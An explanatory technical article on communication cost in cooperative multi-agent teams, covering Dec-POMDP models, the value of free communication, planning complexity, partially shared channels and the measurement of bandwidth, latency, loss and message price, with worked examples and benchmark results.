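# Communication cost in teams of cooperating agents: from free-communication models to real channels

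## What free communication means and which costs it leaves out

In the study of cooperating agents, communication cost is the time, energy, money, computing power or attention that a group with a common goal uses to exchange information. An agent here is anything that observes and acts, such as a robot, a movable sensor, a person or a language model (a program that reads and writes text). Researchers have often set this cost to zero, which makes teams easier to plan for and gives an upper limit on the value of communication. But a designer who assumes that communication is free in practice may build a team that spends more on communicating than it gains.

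### A team and its messages

Suppose Mira and Jon are making dinner together. Mira is at the market and can see whether the fish is fresh. Jon is at home and can see whether there is any rice left. He has to start boiling either potatoes or rice before Mira gets back. The market always has vegetables, and the cupboard always has potatoes. Dinner works if Mira brings fresh fish and Jon has boiled potatoes, or if she brings vegetables for a curry and he has boiled rice.

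Mira and Jon are a *team*, meaning two or more agents that try to maximise the same payoff, here a good dinner. What Mira sees at the stalls is her *local observation*. Jon does not know it unless she tells him, and she does not know what is in the cupboard. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent knows to what it does. "Buy fish if it is fresh, otherwise vegetables" is a policy for Mira, and "boil rice if there is any, otherwise potatoes" is one for Jon.

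Each rule is sensible alone, but together they produce fish with rice whenever the fish is fresh and the rice has not run out. Mira and Jon could agree on other rules at breakfast, but no pair of rules works on every evening when a good dinner is possible. Jon must boil rice whenever he has it, or dinner will go wrong on evenings with rice and bad fish. Mira must buy fish whenever it is fresh, or dinner will go wrong on evenings with fresh fish and no rice. These two requirements clash on evenings with both fresh fish and rice. One text from Mira ("fish is fresh") solves the problem, because Jon can then boil potatoes.

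A *message* is an action that changes what a teammate knows and leaves the rest of the world as it was. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) distinguish messages from other actions this way in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, but they acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear in practice. If Jon leaves the empty rice jar on the doormat, for example, he tells Mira something without sending a message. Pynadath and Tambe still classify a team whose members can inform each other only through such actions as a team without communication.

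### The model in symbols

The standard model of such a team is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) defined in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. "Partially observable" means that an agent may not see the whole state, and "decentralized" means that each agent chooses its action using only what it has seen itself. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as a list of nine parts, $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma\rangle$, where $\Omega_i$ here denotes the observation sets.

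| Symbol | Part of the model | In the dinner case |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the $n$ agents | Mira and Jon |
| $S$ | the possible states of the world, with starting probabilities $b_0$ | fish fresh or not, rice left or not, what is in the bag and on the stove |
| $A_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | buy fish or vegetables; boil rice or potatoes |
| $T(s,a,s')$ | the probability that the joint action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$ | the chance that the potatoes are soft after ten more minutes |
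| $R(s,a)$ | the reward that the whole team receives | how good the dinner is |
| $\Omega_i$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive | what Mira sees on the stalls, what Jon finds in the cupboard |
| $O(a,s',o)$ | the probability of the joint observation $o$ after $a$ has led to $s'$ | the chance that stale fish looks fresh |
| $H$ | the horizon, the number of steps | the time until seven, in steps of a few minutes |
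| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, a weight between 0 and 1 on later rewards | 1, since only the dinner counts |

At each step every agent chooses an action, all at the same moment. The world moves to a new state, the team collects one reward, and each agent receives its own observation. Agent $i$ remembers its local history $h_i$, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far, and its policy $\pi_i$ maps $h_i$ to an action $a_i$. The team's joint policy is the set $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, and its value is the expected total reward:

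$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The agents may agree on $\pi$ beforehand. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) point out in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that limits on communication rarely apply before the work starts, so Mira and Jon can plan at breakfast. The *no-communication value* is the largest $V(\pi)$ that any set of local policies can reach when the agents send no messages.

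The *multi-agent POMDP*, or MPOMDP, has the same nine parts but a different kind of policy. A single rule maps the joint history $(h_1, \dots, h_n)$, everything that any agent has seen or done, to a joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, so the problem becomes that of a single agent choosing for everyone. This doesn't require a physical headquarters, because agents that all hold the same joint history and the same rule can each work out the joint action and carry out their own part. The best value in this model is the *free-communication value*. Subtracting the no-communication value from it gives the *value of free communication*, the most that any messages can add for ideal agents, which forget nothing and always find the best policy.

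Recent work described by Amato also treats a group of language models as a Dec-POMDP. Each model's prompt is its local observation, its complete reply is its action, and the limit on dialogue turns is the horizon.

### Five claims in one assumption

*Free communication* is the assumption that turns a team's Dec-POMDP into an MPOMDP, but papers define it differently. Amato requires communication to be "instantaneous, free, and noiseless". Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, require it to be "free of noise, costs and delays". Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, also require unlimited access to the channel. Pynadath and Tambe use the term only for zero message cost and make prompt, correct delivery a separate assumption. In its full sense, the assumption consists of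 five claims, any one of which can fail while the other four hold.

| Claim | Cost it hides | How it fails for Mira and Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent shares every observation | bandwidth | Jon cannot describe every shelf in the kitchen |
| Messages arrive at once | latency | Mira reads the text after she has paid |
| Messages arrive intact | loss | the market hall has no signal |
| Messages have no price | message price | typing takes Jon away from the stove |
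| The reader understands without effort | the reader's work | Mira has to work out what "the usual" means |

*Bandwidth* is how much information a channel carries per unit of time. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place smoke signals and ships' flags at the low end and the links between servers in a data centre at the high end. *Latency* is the time between sending a message and the reader being able to use it. This includes the time a text sits unread in Mira's bag, however fast the phone network is.

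It is easy to run these two limits together, since a narrow channel also makes a long message late. A simple formula separates them. If a message contains $b$ bits, the channel carries $B$ bits per second, and even the shortest message takes $d$ seconds to get through, then the reader waits about

$$d + \frac{b}{B}$$

More bandwidth shortens the time needed to transmit a message's bits, but not the signal delay. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, where a signal from Earth takes between three and 23 minutes, depending on the planets' positions. With the shortest delay, 180 seconds, an image of 8 million bits sent at one million bits per second arrives after 188 seconds. A channel with ten times the bandwidth reduces that only to 180.8 seconds. Similarly, a lorry full of hard disks moves an enormous amount of data per day but is useless for a question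 that needs an answer within a minute.

A team short of bandwidth has to compress what it sends, while a team with high latency has to leave more decisions to the agents on site. NASA therefore sends the rover high-level guidance and lets it steer itself. Latency can also come from slow processing. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and the American and Soviet governments later installed the Moscow–Washington hotline to cut that delay.

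*Loss* is the chance that a message never arrives. A garbled message that the reader has to throw away counts as lost too. A message can also arrive and be misunderstood, and Spaan and colleagues allow for this by including in their model the probability that the reader will interpret a given message as a given observation. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, the sender of a message knows that its teammates have received it, they know that it knows, and so on without end. Agents lose this certainty when messages can be lost. If Mira and Jon have agreed that she will text only when the fish is fresh, and no text comes, Jon cannot tell whether the fish is bad or the text was lost.

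The *message price* is the energy, money, time or computation the team spends on one message, including what it spends reading it. Goldman and Zilberstein use it to represent the bandwidth a message uses, the effort of computing what to send, or the risk of revealing something to a competitor outside the team. Treating bandwidth as a price is convenient but can mislead, because a model with only a price lets an agent send as much as it is willing to pay for, even when a real channel would be full.

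The remaining cost is the effort of reading messages. It belongs in the message price where it can be quantified, but it should also be considered separately because a message that is very easy to send may be hard to read. The receiver can also fail to understand a message. Dafoe and colleagues observe that even two individuals with identical interests and no limit on data transfer need *common ground*, the background knowledge that both presume when one interprets the other. Building it takes effort in advance. For example, scuba divers agree on a small set of hand signs, each with one precise meaning, before they dive.

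Language models make this cost easy to see. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by the token. A model's *context* is the text available to it when it produces its next output. A message between two models running on one computer hardly needs a channel, but it takes up room in the receiving model's context, and that model has to process every token of it. Pynadath and Tambe had something similar in mind in 2002, for agents of any kind, when they listed "cognitive burden" with noise and delay among the things a fuller version of their model could include.

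### Where the question comes from

Economists studied the cost of information in teams well before computer scientists did. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) proposed starting with the team because it was a particularly simple form of organisation. He listed game theory, statistical decision theory, and Claude Shannon's and Norbert Wiener's theories of communication among the influences that had prompted such analysis. He and Roy Radner developed the idea into a book in the early 1970s. Radner's entry on teams in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* describes the subject as a middle ground between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory.

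Arrow (1982) argues in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that if moving information cost nothing, there would be no reason not to send every fact about resources and technology to one place and compute the best allocation there in one step. The case for letting many people decide therefore rests on information being costly. Yet economists writing about decentralised allocation had mostly looked for schemes that still reached the perfect allocation while sending as little information as possible. In Arrow's reading, this makes sense only if information costs are infinitesimal but not zero. Marschak introduced team theory to account for those costs explicitly. The usual version assigns no cost to individual messages. Instead, the theorist fixes who can tell whom what, so the cost is represented by limits on what each person knows. For example, a manager who knows only the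 stock of one resource must follow a rule that depends only on that stock. Arrow calls this restriction "informational feasibility", and a Dec-POMDP places the same restriction on local policies.

The economists' original team decided once. Pynadath and Tambe added time and explicit messages, and they had a practical complaint in mind. An influential theory of teamwork, joint intentions theory, held that team members must bring about mutual belief at key moments, such as when one of them discovers that the goal has been reached, and it ignored what reaching that belief costs. In their model each step has two phases. The agents first observe and choose messages, then read what has come in and choose their other actions. The reward splits in the same way,

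$$R(s, a, \sigma) = R_A(s, a) + R_\Sigma(s, \sigma), \qquad R_\Sigma(s, \sigma) \le 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the set of messages that the agents send in that step. A message can never earn anything directly. It can only pay through the better actions that follow it. Free communication is the special case in which $R_\Sigma$ is always zero. Pynadath and Tambe concede that real settings rarely look like that. They defend studying the case because some settings may come close to it, and because the extreme shows something of what communication could bring.

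Goldman and Zilberstein built a similar extension, the Dec-POMDP-Com. It adds an alphabet of messages and a cost for each, with a free "null message" for an agent that sends nothing, and leaves out delay for simplicity. Amato notes that a new model isn't strictly necessary. Adding the messages to the agents' actions and observations and subtracting their cost from the reward gives an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Communication may still be easier to think about when it is treated separately.

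### Why the goal has to be shared

All of this assumes that the agents want the same thing. If Jon dislikes fish, he may falsely text Mira that the potatoes are gone. Mira then has to judge whether the message is true as well as whether it was worth sending, and a better phone network won't help her tell whether it is true. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) studied this problem in a conglomerate whose head must choose pay rules that lead the managers of semi-independent units to report accurately and decide well, as if they formed a team.

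Members of a true team have no reason to mislead each other or withhold information. A lie can help only by steering a teammate towards a better action for the common payoff, and a teammate with the true information and the same goal would choose that action anyway. Only the five costs therefore prevent full sharing. A designer should check that the agents share a payoff before using the model. Agents that have different owners or earn individual rewards may look like a team without being one, and a free-communication value calculated for them would leave out whatever they lose to mistrust.

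### The order of work

When agents share a goal, it makes sense to start by calculating the team's value with free communication and with no communication. If the difference is small, messages can't add much, and the designer can stop there. If it is large, the next step is to measure the communication cost on the channel the team will use, since a cost measured on another system can be badly off.

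Once the designer knows the limit on communication and its cost, they can work out when an agent should send a message and, where bandwidth is short, what the message should contain. They then need to change plans that assume prompt delivery so that the plans can cope with late or lost messages. The number of agents and the *topology*, the pattern of who sends messages to whom, come next because both multiply all the earlier costs. The last step is to test whether the communication was worth its cost. This test needs a *matched budget*, which allows the communicating team and the system it is compared with the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens.

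## Calculate what free communication would be worth

Finding the value of free communication takes two calculations and a subtraction. For a small enough problem, pen and paper will do.

### The meeting example

Two agents have to meet at the right site, which is equally likely to be A or B. Each agent makes one observation, which points to the right site with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. Each agent then goes to one site. The team earns 10 if both go to the right site and 0 otherwise.

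Without messages, each agent can act only on its own observation, so it has four possible rules: go where the observation points, go to the other site, always go to A, or always go to B. That makes 16 pairs of rules, few enough to check one by one. If both agents go where their observations point, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the team earns 6.4 on average. If they agree to always go to A, they always meet but are right only half the time, so they earn 5.0. If one follows its observation and the other always goes to A, they earn 4.0. The last two values are the same with B in place of A, and no remaining pair earns more than 1.6. Choosing between rules at random only averages these values, so the no-communication value is 6.4.

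Under free communication both agents know both observations. With probability 0.68 the observations agree (0.64 that both are right, 0.04 that both are wrong), and the agents go where they point. With probability 0.32 the observations disagree. Two equally reliable observations then cancel out, and each site is as likely as it was at the start. The agents can still go to the same site, say A by prior agreement, and half the time it will be the right one. The free-communication value is therefore

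$$10 \times (0.64 + 0.32 \times 0.5) = 8.0$$

and the value of free communication is 8.0 − 6.4 = 1.6. All of it comes from the cases in which the agents saw different things. Silent agents then go to different sites and earn nothing, while agents that have talked at least end up together.

The agents can earn the full 8.0 without sharing everything they observe. Suppose agent 1 sends a single bit, meaning "I saw A" or "I saw B", and both agents go where it indicates. They are right whenever agent 1 is right, so they earn 8.0. Ignoring agent 2's observation loses nothing, because a second observation of equal quality can tie with the first but can't outweigh it. Messages can add at most 1.6, but the calculation doesn't show how many messages are needed to gain that much.

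In the example, free communication helps most when the agents' observations are moderately accurate. If each observation is right with probability $p$, the value with free communication is $10p$. Without communication, the value is the larger of $10p^2$ (each agent follows its own observation) and 5 (both go to a site fixed in advance).

| Chance that an observation is right | No-communication value | Free-communication value | Value of free communication |
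|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Calculating the value of communication is more reliable than guessing how much a team needs to talk. Agents with near-perfect sight mostly agree without messages, and agents that see almost nothing have nothing useful to share. Messages are worth most in between, at about $p = 0.71$, where agents that can't communicate are about to switch from going to a fixed site to acting on their own observations.

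### Why full sharing sets the limit

Pynadath and Tambe proved that no team can beat one that shares every observation for free, because the sharing team can imitate any other. Suppose a team earns $K$ on average, whether its agents stay silent, send occasional messages, or even lie. Now suppose the same agents broadcast every observation instead. Each agent then knows everything that anyone has seen, and it also knows the rules that the original team followed. It can therefore work out which messages the original team would have sent, what its counterpart in that team would know by now, and what that counterpart would do next. If every agent acts as its counterpart would, the sharing team behaves like the original team in every situation and also earns $K$. The best plan for the sharing team must earn at least as much, so the free-communication value is at least as high as what any team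 can earn.

In the meeting example, the sharing team can earn the same 6.4 as the silent team if each agent ignores what the other saw. Sharing gives the agents extra options that they never have to use.

The same reasoning applies to real, imperfect channels. A team that hears everything immediately can imitate a team with slow messages by waiting before it uses them, or a team with a narrow or unreliable channel by ignoring part of what it hears. A penalty for sending messages only lowers the payoff. So for ideal agents, no real channel is worth more than free communication.

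A designer who knows the channel's minimum delay can sometimes find a tighter upper limit. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, considered teams in which every observation reaches the other agents $k$ steps late. They proved that the best value with a delay of $k$ steps is at least the best value with a delay of $k+1$ steps. Free communication is the case $k = 0$. If messages on the real channel take at least one step to arrive, the best value for $k = 1$ is also an upper limit, and often a lower one than the free-communication value.

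### Why the free-communication value is easier to find

When agents share all their observations, a planner can solve each situation separately. In the meeting example, there are four possible combinations of observations (A and A, A and B, B and A, B and B), and the planner picks the best pair of destinations for each without considering the other three. Without communication, agent 1 must make the same choice on seeing A whether agent 2 saw A or B. Agent 2's choices are limited in the same way, so the planner must evaluate all the choices together.

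This is manageable when each agent makes one observation, but it quickly becomes unmanageable when the agents act over several steps, as in the *tiger problem*, a standard test for planning algorithms. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure. At each step, each agent either opens a door or listens, which gives a noisy hint about where the tiger is. The team earns 20 if both open the treasure door, and loses 2 if both listen, 50 if both open the tiger's door, and 100 if they open different doors. After either agent opens a door, the tiger and treasure are placed at random again.

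A silent agent needs an instruction for every sequence of sounds it might have heard. Two agents therefore have 729 possible joint policies for two steps, about 4.8 million for three, and about 200 trillion for four. A planner for a team that shares its observations can avoid this search, because the best next action depends only on the *belief*, the probability of each state of the world given everything observed so far. After seven rounds of listening, two agents may have heard any of 16,384 joint sequences, but since every sound is equally reliable, only the difference between the number of "left" and "right" sounds matters, which leaves 15 different beliefs. The planner starts from the last step, finds the best joint action for each belief, and works backwards.

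Complexity theory compares problems by how fast the computing effort they require grows with their size. A computer can solve a problem in the class P in polynomial time, which grows at most as a fixed power of the size. For a problem in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. A problem in PSPACE needs at most polynomial memory, with no limit on time. For a problem in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. The hardest problems in a class are called complete. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents and a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time.

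Free communication, which lets the team plan as one agent, turns the problem into an ordinary POMDP, the single-agent version of the model. Pynadath and Tambe proved that planning is then PSPACE-complete, and they sorted team problems by what the agents can see and what messages cost:

| | Each agent sees the whole state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Even pooled observations leave doubt | Agents observe nothing |
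|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at a price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free communication | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Each entry means "complete for that class". The top two rows are identical, so a channel with a communication cost doesn't make planning any easier in general than having no channel. The planner can use messages but must also decide when to send them. Messages make no difference in the outer columns, because the agents either all know the state already or have nothing to report. Pynadath and Tambe conclude from the middle columns that extra sensors improve decisions and may also move a team with free communication from PSPACE to P. They also warn that easier planning doesn't mean better results. Removing all the sensors takes a silent team from NEXP to NP, but the team would probably perform worse.

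These are worst-case results, and some silent teams are easier to plan for. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that the problem is only NP-complete when the pooled observations reveal the state and each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world. Even with free communication, the team problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, because the single-agent problem is already undecidable.

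If the no-communication value is too hard to compute, a designer can simulate any silent policy, even a crude one, and use its payoff instead. That payoff is at most the true no-communication value, so subtracting it from the free-communication value gives a gap at least as large as the true one. If the gap is small, messages can't be worth much. If it is large, messages may be valuable or the silent policy may just be poor, so it is worth improving the policy before buying radios.

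### Teams that can share some of the time

Most real teams can communicate at some moments and not at others. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) model such teams in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*. One motivating example is a rescue by aircraft and boats in an area where someone is jamming signals.

The *semi-decentralized* model gives each agent $i$ a clock $\tau_i$, the time until it can next share. While the clock is zero, the agent writes what it has seen and done to a shared memory, the blackboard, and reads what the other connected agents have written. A joint rule $\pi_c$ then maps the blackboard's contents $m_c$ to an action for every connected agent. While the clock is above zero, the agent uses its own memory $m_i$ and its own rule $\pi_i$.

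The clocks change at random, with probabilities that can depend on the state and on the agents' actions. An agent can therefore act to regain contact, for example by flying out of a valley, and a good policy weighs that against continuing the task. If every clock is always at zero, the model is an MPOMDP, and if the blackboard is always empty, it is a Dec-POMDP. The model also covers delayed and priced messages. Since it contains the Dec-POMDP, planning is again NEXP-complete. Sharing is still instant, intact and free whenever it is possible, so the benchmark values below measure only the effect of limited access to the channel.

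Al-Husseini and colleagues find the best policy with RS-SDA\*, an exact search algorithm based on A\*. It builds policies one decision at a time. For each unfinished policy, it calculates an optimistic estimate, the value the policy could still reach if the rest of the task were easier than it is. As in the upper-limit argument, assuming more sharing than the agents will have can only raise the estimate. The algorithm always extends the unfinished policy with the highest estimate. When a finished policy ranks first, no other can beat it, because even the optimistic estimates of the others are no higher. To keep the search manageable, the algorithm merges histories that lead to the same prospects and solves the fully shared parts by working backwards over beliefs. Making one decision at a time also greatly reduces the work. At the third step of the tiger problem, two silent agents need eight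 instructions between them, each a choice of three actions. Choosing all eight at once means comparing 6,561 combinations, whereas choosing them in turn means considering 24 options along any one line of search.

They ran the algorithm on versions of four standard test problems and on a new one about medical evacuation. Each problem has its own rule for when the two agents may share information. In the firefighting problem, two agents choose which of three burning houses to tackle. In box pushing, they move boxes to a goal area, and a large box needs both of them. In the Mars problem, two rovers visit four sites, including two where a single rover can take the sample and two where both must drill together. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a boat must work together to collect a patient and take the patient to hospital. The last column is calculated here from their values.

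| Problem (steps) | When the agents can share | No sharing | Partial sharing | Full sharing | Part of the gap that partial sharing closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (8) | 75% chance when both listen | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 | 42% |
| Firefighting (5) | when both are at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| Box pushing (4) | when both are on marked squares | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100% |
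| Mars (6) | along the right-hand side of the grid, while work remains | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | over 99% |
| Mars (6) | at or next to the same unfinished sampling site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
| Evacuation (6) | near the patient or hospital, when one has arrived and the other is one square away | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 91% |
| Evacuation (7) | as above | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

Free communication is worth 1.44 in both Mars rows, but one arrangement of meeting points recovers almost all of that value and the other recovers none. A third arrangement, with sharing at the drilling sites, also recovers almost all of it, probably because the rovers have to coordinate there anyway. The ranking can change with the number of steps. With four steps instead of six, sharing at the sampling sites recovers about half of the gap and sharing on the right-hand side recovers none.

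For the evacuation problem at seven steps, Al-Husseini and colleagues report that partial sharing recovers about 96% of the fully shared value of 6.62. The silent team already earns 3.27, so partial sharing closes 92% of the gap between silence and full sharing. The two measures differ much more in the tiger problem, where partial sharing recovers 57% of the fully shared value but closes 42% of the gap. The share of the gap is the better measure of a channel because it excludes what the team earns without communicating.

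The running times illustrate the complexity results. For the tiger problem at eight, nine and ten steps, planning with full sharing took less than a second each time on a desktop computer, while planning without sharing took 1, 6 and 271 seconds.

### What the size of the gap decides

If free communication would improve the team's result only slightly, there is no need to investigate further. In the firefighting problem, the team loses 1 for each level of fire in each house at each step. Full sharing over five steps saves 0.09, less than a tenth of the loss from one level of fire in one house for one step. A real radio would probably not be worth using for so small a gain. A likely reason the gain is small is that an agent sees only whether its house appears to be on fire, and it often sees wrongly, so its reports would be weak evidence for a teammate.

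A large gap sets an upper limit on how much communication cost is worthwhile. In the eight-step tiger problem, a channel can add at most 35.5 over the whole run. If it costs more than that, no rule for using it will make it worthwhile. If it costs less, it may be worthwhile, but the gap alone can't settle the question. In the meeting example the limit is 1.6 per meeting, and whether the channel is worthwhile below that limit depends on the cost of each message.

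Before concluding from a small gap that the agents needn't communicate, the designer should check that the gap stays small when the model changes slightly. In the evacuation problem, full sharing is worth less than 0.02 with six steps but 3.35 with seven, which is more than the silent team earns in total. Sensor quality can matter as much, as the table for the meeting example showed.

The gap also depends on what each agent could find out on its own. Spaan and colleagues describe a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which two agents must meet at one of two places. Meeting in the right one earns a large reward, and meeting in the other brings an equally large penalty. Either agent can learn which is which by visiting a priest, for a small penalty. If the agents can't communicate, both visit the priest and then meet in the right place, but if they can, only one needs to go. Leaving aside any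 time saved, the value of free communication therefore equals the penalty for one visit, however large the reward is.

### Where the calculation misleads

The single-agent problem is easier for its size, but that size grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with three actions and two possible observations each have 9 joint actions and 4 joint observations. Ten such agents have 59,049 joint actions and 1,024 joint observations, and the state usually grows too, because it has to describe every agent's situation. Spaan and colleagues cited this growth as one reason to avoid the pooled problem. In their approach, each agent plans over its own local state and a few shared features that no agent can influence.

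With a large team, the designer will often have to approximate the free-communication value. An approximate planner may return a policy for the sharing team that earns less than the best one. The gap then looks too small, and the designer may drop communication that was worth having. It is safer to overestimate the value, for instance by assuming that every agent sees the true state. In the meeting example, this assumption raises the value from 8.0 to 10 and the apparent gap from 1.6 to 3.6. This upper bound on the gap is crude, but if it is small, the true gap is small too.

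The word "ideal" can also mislead. Pynadath and Tambe's proof assumes agents that remember everything and can ignore a message without penalty. Real agents may do neither, and some do worse with communication than without it. Real agents can also gain more from messages than the calculated gap. Suppose the two agents in the meeting example are badly designed and, without messages, pick their sites at random, earning 2.5. If one of them now uses its observation to tell the other where to go, and both comply, they earn 8.0. They gain 5.5, rather than the supposed maximum of 1.6, because the message repairs a bad policy as well as passing on an observation. No pair of agents with these observations can average more than 8.0, but the 1.6 difference limits the gain only for a team that already plays its best silent policy.

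It is also tempting to keep the policy that comes out of the free-communication calculation and run it on the real channel. That policy needs the pooled observations, and without the messages no agent has them. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, worked through what happens in a version of the tiger problem where each agent hears the correct side with probability 0.7. With free communication, the best plan is to listen until the hints point clearly one way and then open the other door together. If both agents hear the tiger on the left in the first round, that is enough. Now suppose the agents can't talk, and each assumes that the other heard what it heard. They open different doors whenever they heard different sides, which happens 42% of the time, and lose 100. Acting on the first hint in this way earns −36.7 on average. (In the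 meeting example the same shortcut does no harm, since it amounts to each agent following its own observation.)

Agents can avoid such clashes by acting only on what the whole team knows, but then each agent has to ignore what it alone has heard. Roth showed that a silent team following this rule never opens a door. Without reports, the evidence for left and right always balances, so the team listens forever and receives a reward of −2 at every step.

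Some messages are therefore necessary, and their timing matters as much as their number. Roth ran 20,000 six-step trials with agents that used the free-communication plan but differed in when they reported observations. Agents that reported every observation earned 7.14 on average. (Values here are lower than in the table above because Roth's runs are shorter, the hearing is worse and later rewards count for less.) Agents that reported only when it looked likely to improve the team's next action sent about half as many observations and earned 5.31. Agents that sent as many observations as this selective group, but at random moments, lost 2.18.

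## Measure what messages cost on the real channel

Since each of the five claims behind free communication can fail on its own, each needs its own measurement.

### One measurement for each claim

The designer first needs to know how long an agent has between observing something and having to act on it, and how large its complete observations are. Free communication means sharing everything, so the test should use complete observations even if the team later uses shorter messages.

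For bandwidth, compare what the team has to send with what the channel delivers. Suppose $n$ agents each send $b$ bits per decision and decide every $\Delta$ seconds, and their shared channel delivers $G$ bits per second when all of them are sending. The load on the channel is

$$\rho = \frac{n\,b}{\Delta\,G}$$

A load of 0.1 means the messages take up a tenth of the channel's time. Above 1, messages arrive faster than the channel can send them, so each one waits longer than the one before. In a simulation in *TriMedium* (2026), an underwater vehicle sends camera images to shore through a surface station and a drone. It takes an image every 12 seconds. If it sends them as PNG files, which keep every detail, new images are ready before the earlier ones have been sent, and the delay keeps growing.

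For latency, the useful number is the age of the information when the reader can act on it, which is the latency plus the time the sender spent preparing the message. This age should be well below the time available for the decision, but even then the world may have changed in the meantime. The best check is to record what every agent saw, replay the records to the team with the measured delay, and see how far the payoff falls.

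Loss has to be measured on whole messages, at the distances where the team will work. Radios cut a long message into packets. If each packet is lost independently with probability $q$, a message of $k$ packets arrives complete with probability $(1-q)^k$. At 1% packet loss, a message of 29 packets is incomplete about a quarter of the time. Small tests can also understate loss. If all 100 test messages arrive, the true loss rate could still be about 3%.

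The message price has to be in the same units as the payoff. In the meeting example, free communication is worth 1.6 points per meeting, and full sharing takes two messages. If one point is worth a euro and a message costs a cent, full sharing costs 0.02 points per meeting, or about 1% of what it can add.

You can test whether the reader understands without effort by running it twice on the same cases, once with the sender's message and once with the sender's observation, and measuring how often it chooses the same action. A language model can give different answers to identical input, so the fair comparison is how often the reader agrees with itself across two identical runs.

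| Claim | What to measure | Result that makes free communication a fair approximation | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent shares every observation | load $\rho$ with everyone sending | below about 0.1 | above 1 |
| Messages arrive at once | age of the information at use | a replay with this delay loses under 5% of the value of free communication | the information arrives after the decision |
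| Messages arrive intact | share of whole messages lost | a replay with these losses loses under 5% of that value | the replayed team does no better than a silent one |
| Messages have no price | cost of sharing everything, including reading | under 5% of that value | more than the whole value |
| The reader understands without effort | how often the message leads to the same action as the observation | as often as the reader agrees with itself | no more often than with no message |

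The limits of 0.1 and 5% are rules of thumb, and a team with more at stake should tighten them. If a result falls between the two columns, the team needs a plan that accounts for communication cost.

### Cars that share what they see

A car across a junction may see what a lorry hides from another car. For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) fitted three cars and a roadside post with laser scanners and commercial C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything) radios, which let vehicles exchange data directly. They drove the cars through intersections, motorway ramps and car parks. To test the channel under load, they had every agent send data at 5 megabits per second while receiving from the other three, and logged throughput, delay and loss every 100 milliseconds.

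They also tested six published methods for sharing features between cars. Features are the numerical description of a scene that a neural network extracts from the scan. The scanners produce ten frames per second, so each car has to receive its partners' data within 100 milliseconds to keep up. The table shows the results for one car with three partners. The accuracy score (mean average precision) runs from 0 to 1 and counts a car as found if the predicted box and the true one overlap by at least half of the area they cover together.

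| Method | Data per frame | Time over the radio | Accuracy with unlimited communication | Accuracy over the radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| V2VAM | 1.27 MB | 11.3 s | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.01 MB | 10.0 s | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |

A car working alone scores between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on the car and the detector. With unlimited communication, V2VNet more than triples that score, but over the real radio it gains almost nothing. A designer who assumed free communication would choose ERMVP, but CoSDH, which ranks last under that assumption, performs best on the real channel. It closes about three quarters of the gap between a car working alone and one with unlimited communication.

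Even CoSDH fails the bandwidth test. It produces 178,500 bytes per frame, or 14.3 megabits per second, and needs 893 milliseconds to send each frame, which implies that the channel delivers 1.6 megabits per second. The load, the ratio of these two rates, is therefore 8.9. The true load may be higher, because CoSDH's times rise in exact proportion to the number of senders, as if the channel always delivered 1.6 megabits per second. V2X-ViT's data moved at only 0.8 megabits per second with three senders. At that rate, CoSDH would need 1.8 seconds per frame.

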